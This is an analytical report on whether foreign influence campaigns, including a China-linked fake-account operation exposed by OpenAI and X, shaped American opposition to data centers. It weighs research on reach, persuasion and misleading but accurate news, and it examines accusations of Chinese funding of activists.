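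On June 24, 2026, a video using the name of the technology site TechCrunch warned that a magnitude 7.4 earthquake could strike the area. The website hosting it had been registered three days earlier. On June 30, an imitation of Gizmodo, another technology site, claimed that weak power infrastructure could ruin the investment. A third video, on July 7, posed as a message from Iran's military and presented the data center as a legitimate target. It drew more than 1.6 million views, far more than either of the others.

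In *Fact Check*, written for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Malashenko (2026) examined the Gizmodo imitation. The fake site copied Gizmodo's design, linked to real Gizmodo pages and credited a real Gizmodo reporter, Webb Wright, but his name linked to a different writer's page. Malashenko concluded that Gizmodo had never published the article, a finding that did not depend on whether Armenia's grid is reliable.

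That article is the closest of the three to the campaign's posts about American data centers, because it also complained of a strained grid. Some of its claims about Armenian power may be right. But it cited no outside sources and included no interviews, whereas the campaign's operators linked to genuine reporting.

In March, accounts in Storm-1516's network also spread a false story that Armenia had given a Turkish company a 40-year concession over a transport corridor. According to Recorded Future, a legitimate Turkish outlet had published the story first. Readers who checked only the publisher would have believed it, just as those who checked only the capacity price would have trusted the Maryland strip.

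This operation habitually fabricates stories. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examines 45 of its campaigns against Armenia since the spring of 2025, with invented stories ranging from assassinations to marriage scandals. The operation used this existing system when it took up the data center as a new subject.

### Chinese state media under their own names

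Chinese state media openly complained about American electricity bills. In November 2025, the state broadcaster CGTN ran *AI data center boom drives U.S. electricity costs higher* by Mphuthing (2025), which attributed sharply rising costs "in large part" to data centers. The following March, the state newspaper China Daily published *AI boom sends electricity bills in US skyrocketing* by Lin (2026), which opens with the co-owner of a brewery in Saratoga Springs, New York, whose bill had doubled in a month. China Daily called demand from data centers and AI "one key factor" in rising prices and quoted an American economist, Aaron Pacitti of Siena University, who agreed.

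In places this coverage is less accurate than the covert comics. Saratoga Springs is outside PJM's territory, and one brewery's winter bill is poor evidence about data centers. A CGTN video from October 2025, quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers*, blamed data centers for a "major spike in energy prices" in several regions, including the West Coast, though it also mentioned the age of the American grid. In California, wildfires explain much more of the increase than data centers do.

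Still, a reader who sees the name China Daily can find out who owns the newspaper and take that into account. A researcher quoted in *China Didn't Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026) called it "totally normal" for English-language Chinese outlets to pick up stories from the American press. The state media reports were one-sided, but their writers did not pose as Maryland residents.

### The campaign against rare earth companies

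OpenAI compares its findings with a 2022 campaign about rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. China dominates the rare earths market. A network of fake accounts called Spamouflage or Dragonbridge disparaged Lynas Rare Earths, an Australian company, over a processing plant it planned in Texas. The network then targeted Canada's Appia Rare Earths & Uranium and USA Rare Earth after announcements of new production in North America. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant judged that the network's goal was to damage China's competitors.

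OpenAI compares the campaign against the Texas plant mainly to the false stories about ChatGPT, because fake accounts attacked a named company in both cases. The published descriptions of the data center comics mention no company. The Texas plant is still a fair precedent for the comics, since it was also an industrial project that people could oppose on local grounds.

OpenAI also points to China's five-year plans. The 2021 plan prioritized high-end rare earth materials, a year before the attacks on Lynas, and in late 2025 the Communist Party adopted recommendations that elevated AI. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because five-year plans name so many industries that an investigator could find a match for almost any target. OpenAI also acknowledges that the market positions differ, since China was protecting its lead in rare earths, while the United States leads in AI.

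### Research on accurate news that misleads

Accurate news can mislead people even without a foreign operation. *Junk News & Information Sharing During the 2019 UK General Election* (2020) examined 22 popular stories from unreliable sites and found that nearly all of them reworked reporting from established outlets, often exaggerating it.

Goel, Green and colleagues, in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news for promoting potentially misleading narratives*, studied the same habit on a much larger scale. One of their examples is a Washington Post headline, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths." It was true, but mostly because the great majority of Americans had been vaccinated by then. Suppose 900,000 people in a city of a million are vaccinated, and the death rate is 20 per 100,000 among the vaccinated and 100 per 100,000 among the unvaccinated. The vaccine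 cuts the risk of death by four-fifths, yet 180 of the 280 people who die were vaccinated. Users who shared articles from unreliable anti-vaccine sites were also disproportionately likely to share the Post's article.

The researchers took a panel of 1.6 million American Twitter users and kept the roughly 420,000 news links that at least 20 of them had shared between May 2018 and November 2021. For each mainstream article, they calculated how strongly its sharers overlapped with the sharers of articles from sites that regularly published falsehoods, adjusting for the article's popularity. They then compared the top 1 percent of articles on this measure with articles from the same outlets that fell outside the top 5 percent.

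Software reduced these articles to short statements such as "vaccine kill people", and the researchers counted how many also recurred in fake news or appeared in claims that fact-checkers had rejected. The mainstream articles favored by sharers of fake news contained an average of 0.94 such statements, versus 0.58 in the comparison group. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the audience's politics, with odds about 1.24 times as high.

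That is a modest effect, and the software could not tell whether a statement was true. It counted, for example, the statement that Russians hacked the Democratic National Committee, which the Mueller investigation found to be true. Unreliable sites wrote about the hack often, sometimes to deny it. Part of the difference may therefore arise only because unreliable sites and serious newspapers cover the same controversies. Still, the study supports the idea that people who spread false stories also look for true ones they can use. Goel told the University of Maryland that such users are "leveraging the credibility of these sources".

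In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) tested how vaccine headlines changed people's willingness to be vaccinated, in experiments with 18,725 people in total. They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, weighting each link by how many people had seen it.

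According to *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, from the infectious disease research center CIDRAP, links that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more damage per view but received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered the intention to be vaccinated by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, compared with 0.05 points for the flagged ones. More than 50 million people saw one Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his shot.

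These figures are predictions from survey answers, not counts of people who refused a vaccine. But the gap between 2.28 and 0.05 is so wide that even a large error would not change which is larger. Fact-checkers who look only for false statements will miss most of the material that misleads people.

It is less clear how far this applies to data centers. The Tribune story misled people who concluded that the vaccine was more dangerous than it was. Someone in Baltimore who concluded from the campaign's posts that data centers had raised the local price of capacity would have been right. But the same posts could mislead a reader in Oregon, or one who concluded that data centers explained all of a January bill. The Tribune also posted its story to its own enormous audience, so the research provides little evidence about what a few dozen obscure accounts can achieve by posting someone else's story.

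A later study, *Information Pathways and Voids in Critical German Online Communities* (2025), helps explain why the operators attached news links. It examined vaccine critics on Telegram and X and identified five purposes for sharing mainstream news. One was to pass on a link without comment, perhaps with a headline or quotation. Many of the January posts about the capacity auction looked like this.

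The links may have made the posts look credible even to people who never opened them. NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles* describes a study of more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020, in which people shared 75 percent of news links without clicking on them. Anyone who shared the Southern Maryland Chronicle's article without opening it would have missed the details that complicate the comic's argument.

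### Alethea's findings and Richards's objection

Alethea studied foreign messages about data centers from January to June 2026 and sorted them into three layers: state media that published openly, covert operations such as Storm-1516, and anonymous pages that posted AI-generated material in bulk. The anonymous pages included "Life in Oklahoma" and "Only in Montana," Facebook pages run from Bangladesh. Alethea counted roughly 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media, or about four a day.

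Alethea says that American opposition to data centers is real and that foreign states did not create it. It thinks real grievances attract these states because they can attach their message to existing anger. Alethea told Richards that foreign actors often don't invent falsehoods, probably because they have realized they don't need to.

Richards accepts that the posts are real but objects to putting them all in one category. He found that most of Alethea's examples repeated American work. Pro-Russian accounts reposted thermal images of data centers that PBS had filmed and broadcast, and Chinese outlets covered concerns about household bills that Reuters, the Brookings Institution and the New York Times had already raised. Few of the examples were fabrications aimed at Americans or American projects. Richards argues that placing accurate journalism beside Storm-1516's fake earthquake in a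 report makes the journalism look suspect too.

Alethea's report groups together material that should be kept separate. The clearest fabrications it describes concern a building in Armenia, although its subject is opposition to data centers in the United States. The count of 700 mentions does not separate accurate reports from false ones. Alethea puts the Maryland comic in the same layer as the Bangladeshi pages because AI produced both, though OpenAI traced the comic to a managed team with government clients. Sorting material by the tool that made it obscures whether the speakers were honest about who they were, which matters most to a reader.

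But Richards's comparison with ordinary journalism fits China Daily much better than the fake Americans. A newspaper that rewrites a Reuters story is taking part in what he calls ordinary flows of information, but a contractor who posts the same story as invented householders is not, even if the story is accurate. Richards does call the Bangladeshi pages "concerning".

The two sides disagree more about the consequences. Alethea wrote that this activity, if left unchecked, leads to "stalled permits, radicalized opposition, and projects that become too politically toxic to finish". But it told Richards that it had not tried to measure impact and that suggesting otherwise "would be dishonest". Alethea sells protection against such campaigns, so the warning also serves as advertising.

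Richards's worry about true reporting has some basis in recent events. Days before OpenAI published its findings, the head of the technology trade group NetChoice said that Americans' anxiety about AI made them susceptible to "disinformation about data centers", according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). In *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms*, Roth fears that critics will keep quiet to avoid being taken for foreign agents.

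According to Alethea, Rybar, a pro-Kremlin channel on the messaging app Telegram, dismissed OpenAI's report and said that American resistance to data centers was "organic". Alethea treats this as a likely attempt to discredit any finding of foreign interference, and it may well have been. But Alethea's own report also calls the opposition homegrown, and that claim does not become false when a propagandist makes it.

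### OpenAI's use of the word "claiming"

In its introduction, OpenAI described the campaign's posts as "claiming" that new data centers were making electricity more expensive for ordinary families. In the next paragraph, it called the stories about ChatGPT data "entirely false". It never said whether the claim about electricity was true, false or partly true.

TechSpot objected to the word in *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign to turn Americans against data centers*, saying that prices really were rising. But it cited the 267 percent figure for wholesale prices as evidence, so its correction was also flawed.

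OpenAI's choice is defensible. Covert accounts can make true claims, and the report was about how the accounts behaved, on which OpenAI has evidence that nobody else has. It has no such advantage in judging PJM's auctions. It also called the debate "legitimate" and said the same of the regional newspaper and the linked news stories. A company trying to pass the complaint off as a Chinese invention would be unlikely to do that.

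Even so, it is awkward that OpenAI judged the claim that damaged its own reputation but said nothing about whether the other claim, which might be accurate, was true. It also wrote that the operators were "framing the new demand as coming from data centers and AI applications", as though this were a slant, when PJM had said much the same. OpenAI could have cited PJM in one sentence to show readers that the complaint had a basis, and as a company building data centers, it had more reason than most to do so.

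### Whether a false identity is wrong when the claim is true

One can reasonably argue that it hardly matters who posted the comics, because a sound argument is still sound if its author lives in China. People also have good reasons to hide their names. An employee who criticizes her utility's secret contract with a data center could lose her job if she signed the post.

Unlike the anonymous employee, who withholds a fact about herself, the campaign's operators supplied false facts about themselves. This difference matters most when the speaker's identity is part of the evidence. "We foot the bill" describes the speaker's own experience, so a reader in Maryland might reasonably give it more weight from a neighbor than from a stranger who doesn't pay an American electricity bill.

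Readers also use a speaker's identity to judge what a post leaves out. A comic about PJM can't cover all of the power plant retirements, the price cap and the doubts about demand forecasts. If the comic comes from a power producer or an environmental group, readers can guess which of these its creator would rather not mention. They are less likely to consider this when the creator appears to be an ordinary householder.

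Fake accounts also mislead officials trying to gauge how many of their constituents are angry. They probably did little damage in this case because so many real people were already complaining, but in a dispute over one zoning permit, 59 fake residents could outnumber the real ones taking part.

American companies and pressure groups also choose convenient facts, and some hide who pays them. If one of them invented 59 householders, it would be doing the same wrong as this campaign. A rival government's involvement would make the deception worse, because most readers would want to know about that motive, but nobody has shown that any government ordered the posts about electricity.

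CGTN had already made the argument about data centers and electricity bills under its own name before the January posts appeared. The fake accounts added little except the claim that Americans were making it. This suggests that the contractor expected readers to trust an American more than CGTN, unless it was simply selling accounts by the number.

The false identities were therefore wrong even though the auction price was accurate. But exposing the accounts does not refute what they said about electricity. Treating exposure as a refutation further harms people who made the same argument honestly, including residents with real bills and the Maryland publisher who had to explain that he had no connection with the accounts promoting his newspaper's article.

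## Whether the campaign reached anyone or moved opinion

The data center campaign seems to have reached almost nobody. OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout", meaning no sign that the material had spread noticeably beyond the operators' own accounts. Darren Linvill of Clemson University found no engagement with the accounts he identified. X has the best data on who saw the posts but has published none of it, so outsiders can only estimate the size of the audience.

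Some politicians and investors go much further and accuse China of being behind the American backlash against data centers in general. They rely mostly on evidence about state media and donations to activists, rather than on this campaign.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates covert influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation's content travels. Ben Nimmo devised the scale in 2020, before he joined OpenAI.

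| Category | How far the content spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media repeated it |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people repeated it |
| Six | It led to a policy response or other concrete action, or it called for violence |

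OpenAI concluded in its June report that neither the group behind the data center campaign nor a second group, which attacked American tariffs, "appeared to have gained much authentic engagement". It gave a Category One rating only in the section on the tariff group, where it also said that most of the posts it had identified drew little or no visible engagement. It gave the data center campaign no category, but SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* applied the rating without separating the two groups.

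The data center campaign might not qualify for Category One. OpenAI said the operators posted on several platforms, although the published examples all came from X. Posting the same comics on Facebook would have put the campaign in Category Two even if nobody there looked at them. An operation with a million readers in one community on X would stay in Category One. The rating is therefore a poor measure of audience size, and it doesn't measure whether the audience believed what it read.

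### How many people saw the posts

X published no engagement figures. The headline of TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* mentions "thousands of followers", but TNW reported that X's statement gave no follower count and that TechRadar's own writer noted its lack of figures on reach. X counts the views on each post, so it could probably show whether the campaign reached anyone by publishing the total. TNW saw that X's announcement about the accounts had 3.2 million views, almost certainly far more than the accounts ever had.

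The only independent numbers come from Linvill's search. None of the 59 accounts he identified had any engagement, and he thought X had probably suspended them before they could gather a following. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said, calling the episode a "non-story". If all 200 of X's accounts posted as rarely as those 59, they produced only 400 to 600 posts.

His conclusion goes slightly further than his evidence, because people can read a post without liking, sharing or answering it. A few strangers may have found the comics through a hashtag. But accounts with no followers that last only a few days rarely get many readers, so he is probably close to right.

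The complete lack of engagement is odd because the operators' work reports described using accounts to interact with one another so that their posts would look popular. X said the 200 accounts belonged to a farm of 200,000, which could have given every comic thousands of fake likes. X may have suspended the accounts before the operators could inflate the engagement, or the team may have controlled only a small part of the farm.

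Linvill's search of suspended accounts could have missed any successes the campaign had, because an account that X never suspended would have had longer to build an audience. The search also did not cover Facebook, where the team planned to run paid ads. Advertisers can buy views without followers, but OpenAI did not report that the team had bought any ads.

Earlier operations suggest that such campaigns usually, but not always, reach a small audience. DiResta and her colleagues found that 84 percent of the Chinese and Iranian tweets that Twitter shared with researchers in October 2022 had received no likes. But the most successful tweet drew 31,303 engagements, and an Iranian network got some attention on Reddit. A random sample of 90 of those tweets would very likely have missed the most successful one. DiResta also warned that likes can overstate an operation's reach, because accounts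 in a network often promote each other's posts.

Chinese networks have done especially badly at attracting an audience. In 2023, twelve accounts in one network posted the same complaint about President Biden and tariffs on Chinese goods, and the network got minimal engagement and views, according to Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms*. DiResta described most Chinese operations of the past seven years as "spray-and-pray", with mediocre content that nobody engaged with.

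### What Graphika and Clemson found more broadly

Other operations might have done better than the one OpenAI caught. Graphika, a company that analyzes social media, spent a year tracking opposition to data centers on platforms including Facebook, Bluesky and TikTok. According to WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, Graphika analyst Dina Sadek said in June 2026 that the company had "not yet seen evidence of organized or scaled influence operations" that it could trace to a foreign actor, with two exceptions. One was a network of accounts with AI-generated faces that commented on many social issues and occasionally mentioned American technology companies. The other was a set of Facebook pages, often run by people in Bangladesh, that posted AI-generated images against data centers, perhaps only to earn money. Sadek said Americans were leading the online conversation.

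Linvill gave a similar answer that month when a reporter asked whether his group had found a coordinated Chinese effort against data centers. "We haven't found much," he said in Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR story. He said China's armies of bots were not posting much about the subject.

Both searches have limits. Sadek's statement covers only operations that Graphika could trace abroad, so it would leave out a foreign operation that hid its origin well enough to look American. Neither of her exceptions clearly matches the campaign that OpenAI described the same week, which suggests that Graphika had missed it or thought it too small to mention. The 90 posts that Linvill found in August were already five months old in June, when he said he had not found much.

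Researchers who had watched the subject for a year could have missed a few hundred unread posts, but they would probably have noticed an operation that changed the views of tens of millions of people. Such an operation would have needed large accounts, popular videos or help from celebrities. The searches are therefore good evidence against a large foreign campaign on social media, but weak evidence against other small ones.

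Graphika's *The #Americans*, published on October 30, describes three sets of accounts on X linked to Spamouflage, the network that attacked rare earth companies in 2022. Some posed as American voters before the midterm elections. Most of their engagement came from other accounts in the same set, but one account had 13,700 followers and regularly drew responses from real people. Another had more than 200,000 followers, apparently because the operators had bought or hijacked an existing page about Philippine culture. Data centers do not appear among Graphika's key findings, but an operator could also buy or hijack a page to get an audience for electricity comics.

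According to Radio Big Boy's *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find* (2026), Graphika tied 119 accounts on ten platforms to Spamouflage and found that they posted about AI and data centers. This report is unconfirmed and does not name the study, so the figure needs a better source before anyone relies on it.

### What experiments suggest about persuasion

Even if people had seen the posts, they might not have changed their minds. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) analyzed 49 field experiments on American campaign outreach, such as home visits, phone calls and mail. The average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Contact long before an election sometimes changed minds, but the effect faded.

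If experienced campaigns persuade so few people, a handful of comics probably didn't change many minds. Suppose each of Linvill's 90 posts had reached 1,000 different Americans, which is far more than the evidence suggests, and had changed the mind of one reader in a hundred. The campaign would then have won over 900 people. The United States has about 260 million adults, so about 2.6 million of them would have to change their minds to raise national opposition by one percentage point.

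However, these experiments tested open appeals for votes, whereas the people behind the data center campaign hid their role in the comics, which repeated something most Americans already believed. Such comics could change fewer minds, but they might make readers angrier or more likely to attend a public hearing, and measuring average opinion would not show those effects.

Research on Russia's campaign in the 2016 presidential election is a closer comparison, because it concerns foreign accounts that posed as Americans. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, matched the survey answers of about 1,500 Americans with the posts they could have seen. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and most of the heavily exposed were strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful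 relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

That campaign was much bigger than this one and still had no detectable effect on its audience. But most voters have firm opinions about presidential candidates, whereas data centers were a new subject to many Americans in late 2025. The study also measured individual attitudes, not officials' impressions of public opinion.

DiResta (2026) concludes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question. The lack of an audience for the January posts is a stronger reason than any of these experiments to doubt that the posts moved opinion.

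### The accusation that China drives the backlash

The larger accusation was circulating before OpenAI published its report. In mid-May 2026 the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that mainly promotes cryptocurrency, described "three vectors of influence" against American AI: Chinese state media, foreign billionaires, and American leftists whom it accused of having Chinese backing. Sam Lyman, who wrote the report, told WIRED that he became interested after Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion of AI safety in April with four experts, two of them from China.

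Industry groups instead emphasized fake accounts, which were not on his list. They said they were tracking a barrage of bot messages, which they blamed on China and countries in its sphere of influence. They acknowledged to Axios that they could not say precisely how many came from China or its proxies.

The cited examples were weak. They were posts by X users in South Asia, Africa and Poland, and Facebook pages run from Bangladesh, such as "Indiana Life", which had 44,000 followers. None of the accounts described was in China. Many people in Bangladesh earn a living from Facebook pages, and anger about data centers attracts American readers. The post from Africa, about homes in Georgia that had lost water pressure, drew on reporting like that in the New York Times. "Indiana Life" had many more followers than any known account in the data center campaign, so a business with no political aim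 may have reached more Americans than the Chinese contractor.

Chinese state media have criticized American data centers. The Bitcoin Policy Institute called this "openly campaigning", but WIRED noted that the institute's evidence was stories about the protests and rising energy costs, which American outlets had also covered many times. Linvill thought Chinese state media were much more interested in promoting China's own data centers. Samm Sacks, who studies US-China technology relations, said in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) that Chinese outlets were probably "riding that wave" of American division over AI rather than starting a campaign.

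### Money for activists

The accusation about money deserves more attention, because a paid organizer can accomplish more than a comic that nobody reads. It centers on Neville Roy Singham, a wealthy left-wing activist based in Shanghai who critics say has ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Owen (2026), in *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?*, points out that Singham funds the Tricontinental Institute for Social Research, which has repeatedly criticized data centers, and is married to a co-founder of the antiwar group Code Pink. Owen used to be an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

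Masley, whose August review is generally skeptical of Chinese influence, takes this evidence more seriously than the bots. He accepts that a billionaire aligned with the party funds networks of fringe American groups, that some of these groups now pay more attention to data centers, and that they have helped block projects in one or two places. He adds that "lots of angry locals" helped them.

This still leaves large gaps in the argument that Beijing is responsible. Singham may share the Communist Party's views and spend his own money, so his donations do not show that the party paid for anything or gave instructions. A group that receives his money may also spend it on other causes. *From the Trump administration to Kevin O’Leary, there’s a new narrative* (Rogelberg, 2026) examined the claims of the Bitcoin Policy Institute and a similar think tank, the American Energy Institute, and reported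 that the two had found links between progressive American groups and overseas donors, but no direct links to Chinese ones. Several groups named in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report denied Chinese funding or involvement.

Showing that a group changed a town's decision would require evidence that officials would have approved the project without the group's work. Proof that the group had taken Chinese money would not be enough. In most of the local disputes described earlier, residents had objections of their own, such as power lines near their homes.

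Owen also cites the two Chinese scholars at Sanders's event, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, because both have ties to the Chinese government. They spoke openly at the Capitol about AI safety. People may reasonably doubt their sincerity, as Owen does, but listeners knew who they were.

Linvill said he could not rule out that China was quietly paying influencers or others to oppose data centers, although he saw no need for it to. Researchers who study public posts would not normally see private payments, so their failure to find any is weak evidence that none were made. Banks, tax authorities and the FBI are better placed to find them.

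### Kevin O'Leary and the groups in Utah

The most specific accusation, since discredited, came from Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality. He is backing Stratos, a huge data center planned for Box Elder County, Utah. After county officials approved it in May, he said he had received tens of thousands of hostile comments from the same batch of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. He said his staff had found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese government, and he named a nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah, and a political consultancy, Elevate Strategies. He called China's role "an irrefutable fact".

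Both groups denied the accusation. Gabi Finlayson, a partner at Elevate Strategies, said that nobody paid the firm to make content, "let alone any foreign government". Alliance for a Better Utah said O'Leary had described millions of dollars coming from the Communist Party. NPR checked the nonprofit's tax filings and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. The filings could omit a secret payment, but revenue this small and steady suggests the group did not receive millions.

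The technical claim was doubtful. X and Instagram do not show ordinary users the IP addresses of people who comment on their posts, and O'Leary did not explain how his staff had obtained them. Even if many commenters did share IP addresses, that would not show that a government was behind them.

O'Leary later said he had "no evidence" for his statements about the organizers, and he faces a defamation lawsuit over them, according to Richards. He had already agreed to shrink the project after the president of Utah's Senate raised concerns.

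### Requests for investigations

At a public event in May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the opposition to data centers was not all local and that "some of this is foreign-sourced dark money". He also told Fox Business that places trying to build data centers were "getting bombarded with foreign-directed propaganda". Rogelberg found that neither Burgum nor O'Leary had offered concrete evidence.

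In early June, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, for a briefing on influence campaigns by China, Russia and Iran. Their letter cited an estimate that opposition had delayed or obstructed $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia, Axios reported. That figure would include projects that Virginians delayed on their own, so it is not evidence of who organized the opposition.

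On June 10, the day OpenAI published its findings, Republican Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas asked the acting attorney general to investigate an effort "led by the Chinese Communist Party" to manipulate public opinion. Republican Jason Smith, who chairs the House Ways and Means Committee, accused American nonprofits of taking Chinese money and stirring up opposition. The head of the Coalition for Affordability & Prosperity, which opposes regulation of data centers, asked the chairs of the congressional intelligence committees to look into foreign interference.

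The number of accusers makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because most of them drew more attention to the accusation without adding new facts. O'Leary used a graphic from the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report, the House Republicans cited the same report in their letter, and Owen relied on it in September.

None of these requests appears to have produced public findings by early December 2026, so the public case for Chinese funding has changed little since the summer. The lack of public findings does not clear anyone, because the FBI may have briefed members of Congress privately or may still be investigating.

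Officials who have acted against data centers give other reasons. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze data center construction in August. The day after X's announcement, a Fox News interviewer asked him whether China was driving the concerns. He said that China was trying to influence the debate, but that "I haven't done it because of anything said by China", and that he had listened to constituents. A politician would be unlikely to admit that foreign propaganda had swayed him. Still, Republicans in Congress were accusing China, so it would have been easy for him to agree with them.

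Ben Green, who teaches at the University of Michigan, told Rogelberg that if China could turn American opinion so sharply against data centers, it would probably use that power on other subjects too. This is a good objection to the idea that China created the backlash, but it has less force against the claim that China added slightly to a backlash that already existed.

Some sharp critics of Beijing make only limited claims about the effect of Chinese influence efforts. Owen wrote that Chinese propaganda "won't derail" American efforts on AI, though it could make them more expensive. *How China Is Meddling in America’s AI Debate*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, concluded that the campaign OpenAI exposed "seems to have had little effect". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in *China Didn’t Make Americans Hate Data Centers*, saw the campaign as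 part of a pattern of China amplifying legitimate American grievances, and wanted more evidence before estimating its impact.

Masley agrees that foreign activity exists but thinks local opposition is much larger. He argues that hostility to new construction and energy use had grown unnoticed in the United States for years because the country was building so little that used a lot of power, and that AI data centers then gave people something to oppose. That explanation relies partly on his memories of college in the 2010s and would be hard to test. But Masley describes himself as pro-market and pro-growth, and has little sympathy for the attitudes behind the backlash. A foreign plot would have been a convenient explanation for him, which makes his skepticism more persuasive.

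### The interests of OpenAI and X

Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centers came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. He recommended taking such research "with a pinch of salt".

OpenAI reported that the campaign had failed, even though the company would benefit if voters thought that opposition to data centers came from China. Nimmo told reporters, "We didn't see any signs that they succeeded."

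The finding also partly served OpenAI's interests, though, because the company wants people to believe that ChatGPT is a poor tool for propagandists and that its investigators catch them early. Nimmo also devised the scale that OpenAI uses to judge its own cases. Linvill's work therefore matters more than its small size suggests. He isn't building data centers, and he also found no audience using a different source of data.

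X's silence about the size of the audience is harder to interpret, because X had reasons to leave out the number whether it was large or small. A large audience would have shown that X let a bot farm reach its users, though it could also have helped Elon Musk's AI businesses by making the Chinese threat look more serious. A tiny audience would have made the announcement less interesting.

### Whether foreign use makes a claim less credible

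Taylor Budowich, a former Trump White House official who founded a group that supports AI, urged Congress to investigate a story about data centers that he said was "factually dubious" and driven by foreign accounts. These are separate accusations, and either could be true without the other.

The fact that a campaign used a claim does carry a little information about whether the claim is true. The odds form of Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating beliefs, shows how much:

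new odds that the claim is true = old odds × (chance the campaign would post it if true ÷ chance the campaign would post it if false)

If a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, seeing an operation post it may or may not change those odds. Operators who choose claims for their usefulness, without regard to accuracy, are as likely to post the claim if it is false as if it is true, so the odds stay even. If operators usually copy newspapers and are twice as likely to post a claim when it is true, the odds rise to two to one in its favor. A post from an operation that habitually invents stories, such as the Russian one that faked an earthquake warning in Armenia, would lower the odds.

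The data center campaign took its material from genuine news reports, so its use of a claim about capacity prices doesn't make that claim less credible.

DiResta compared the current accusations with those made after 2016, when some people on the left dismissed real opponents as Russian bots. Dismissing opponents this way also leads to bad decisions. If a utility commission ignored complaints about data centers because a Chinese contractor had repeated them, it would still have to decide who pays for the next power line.
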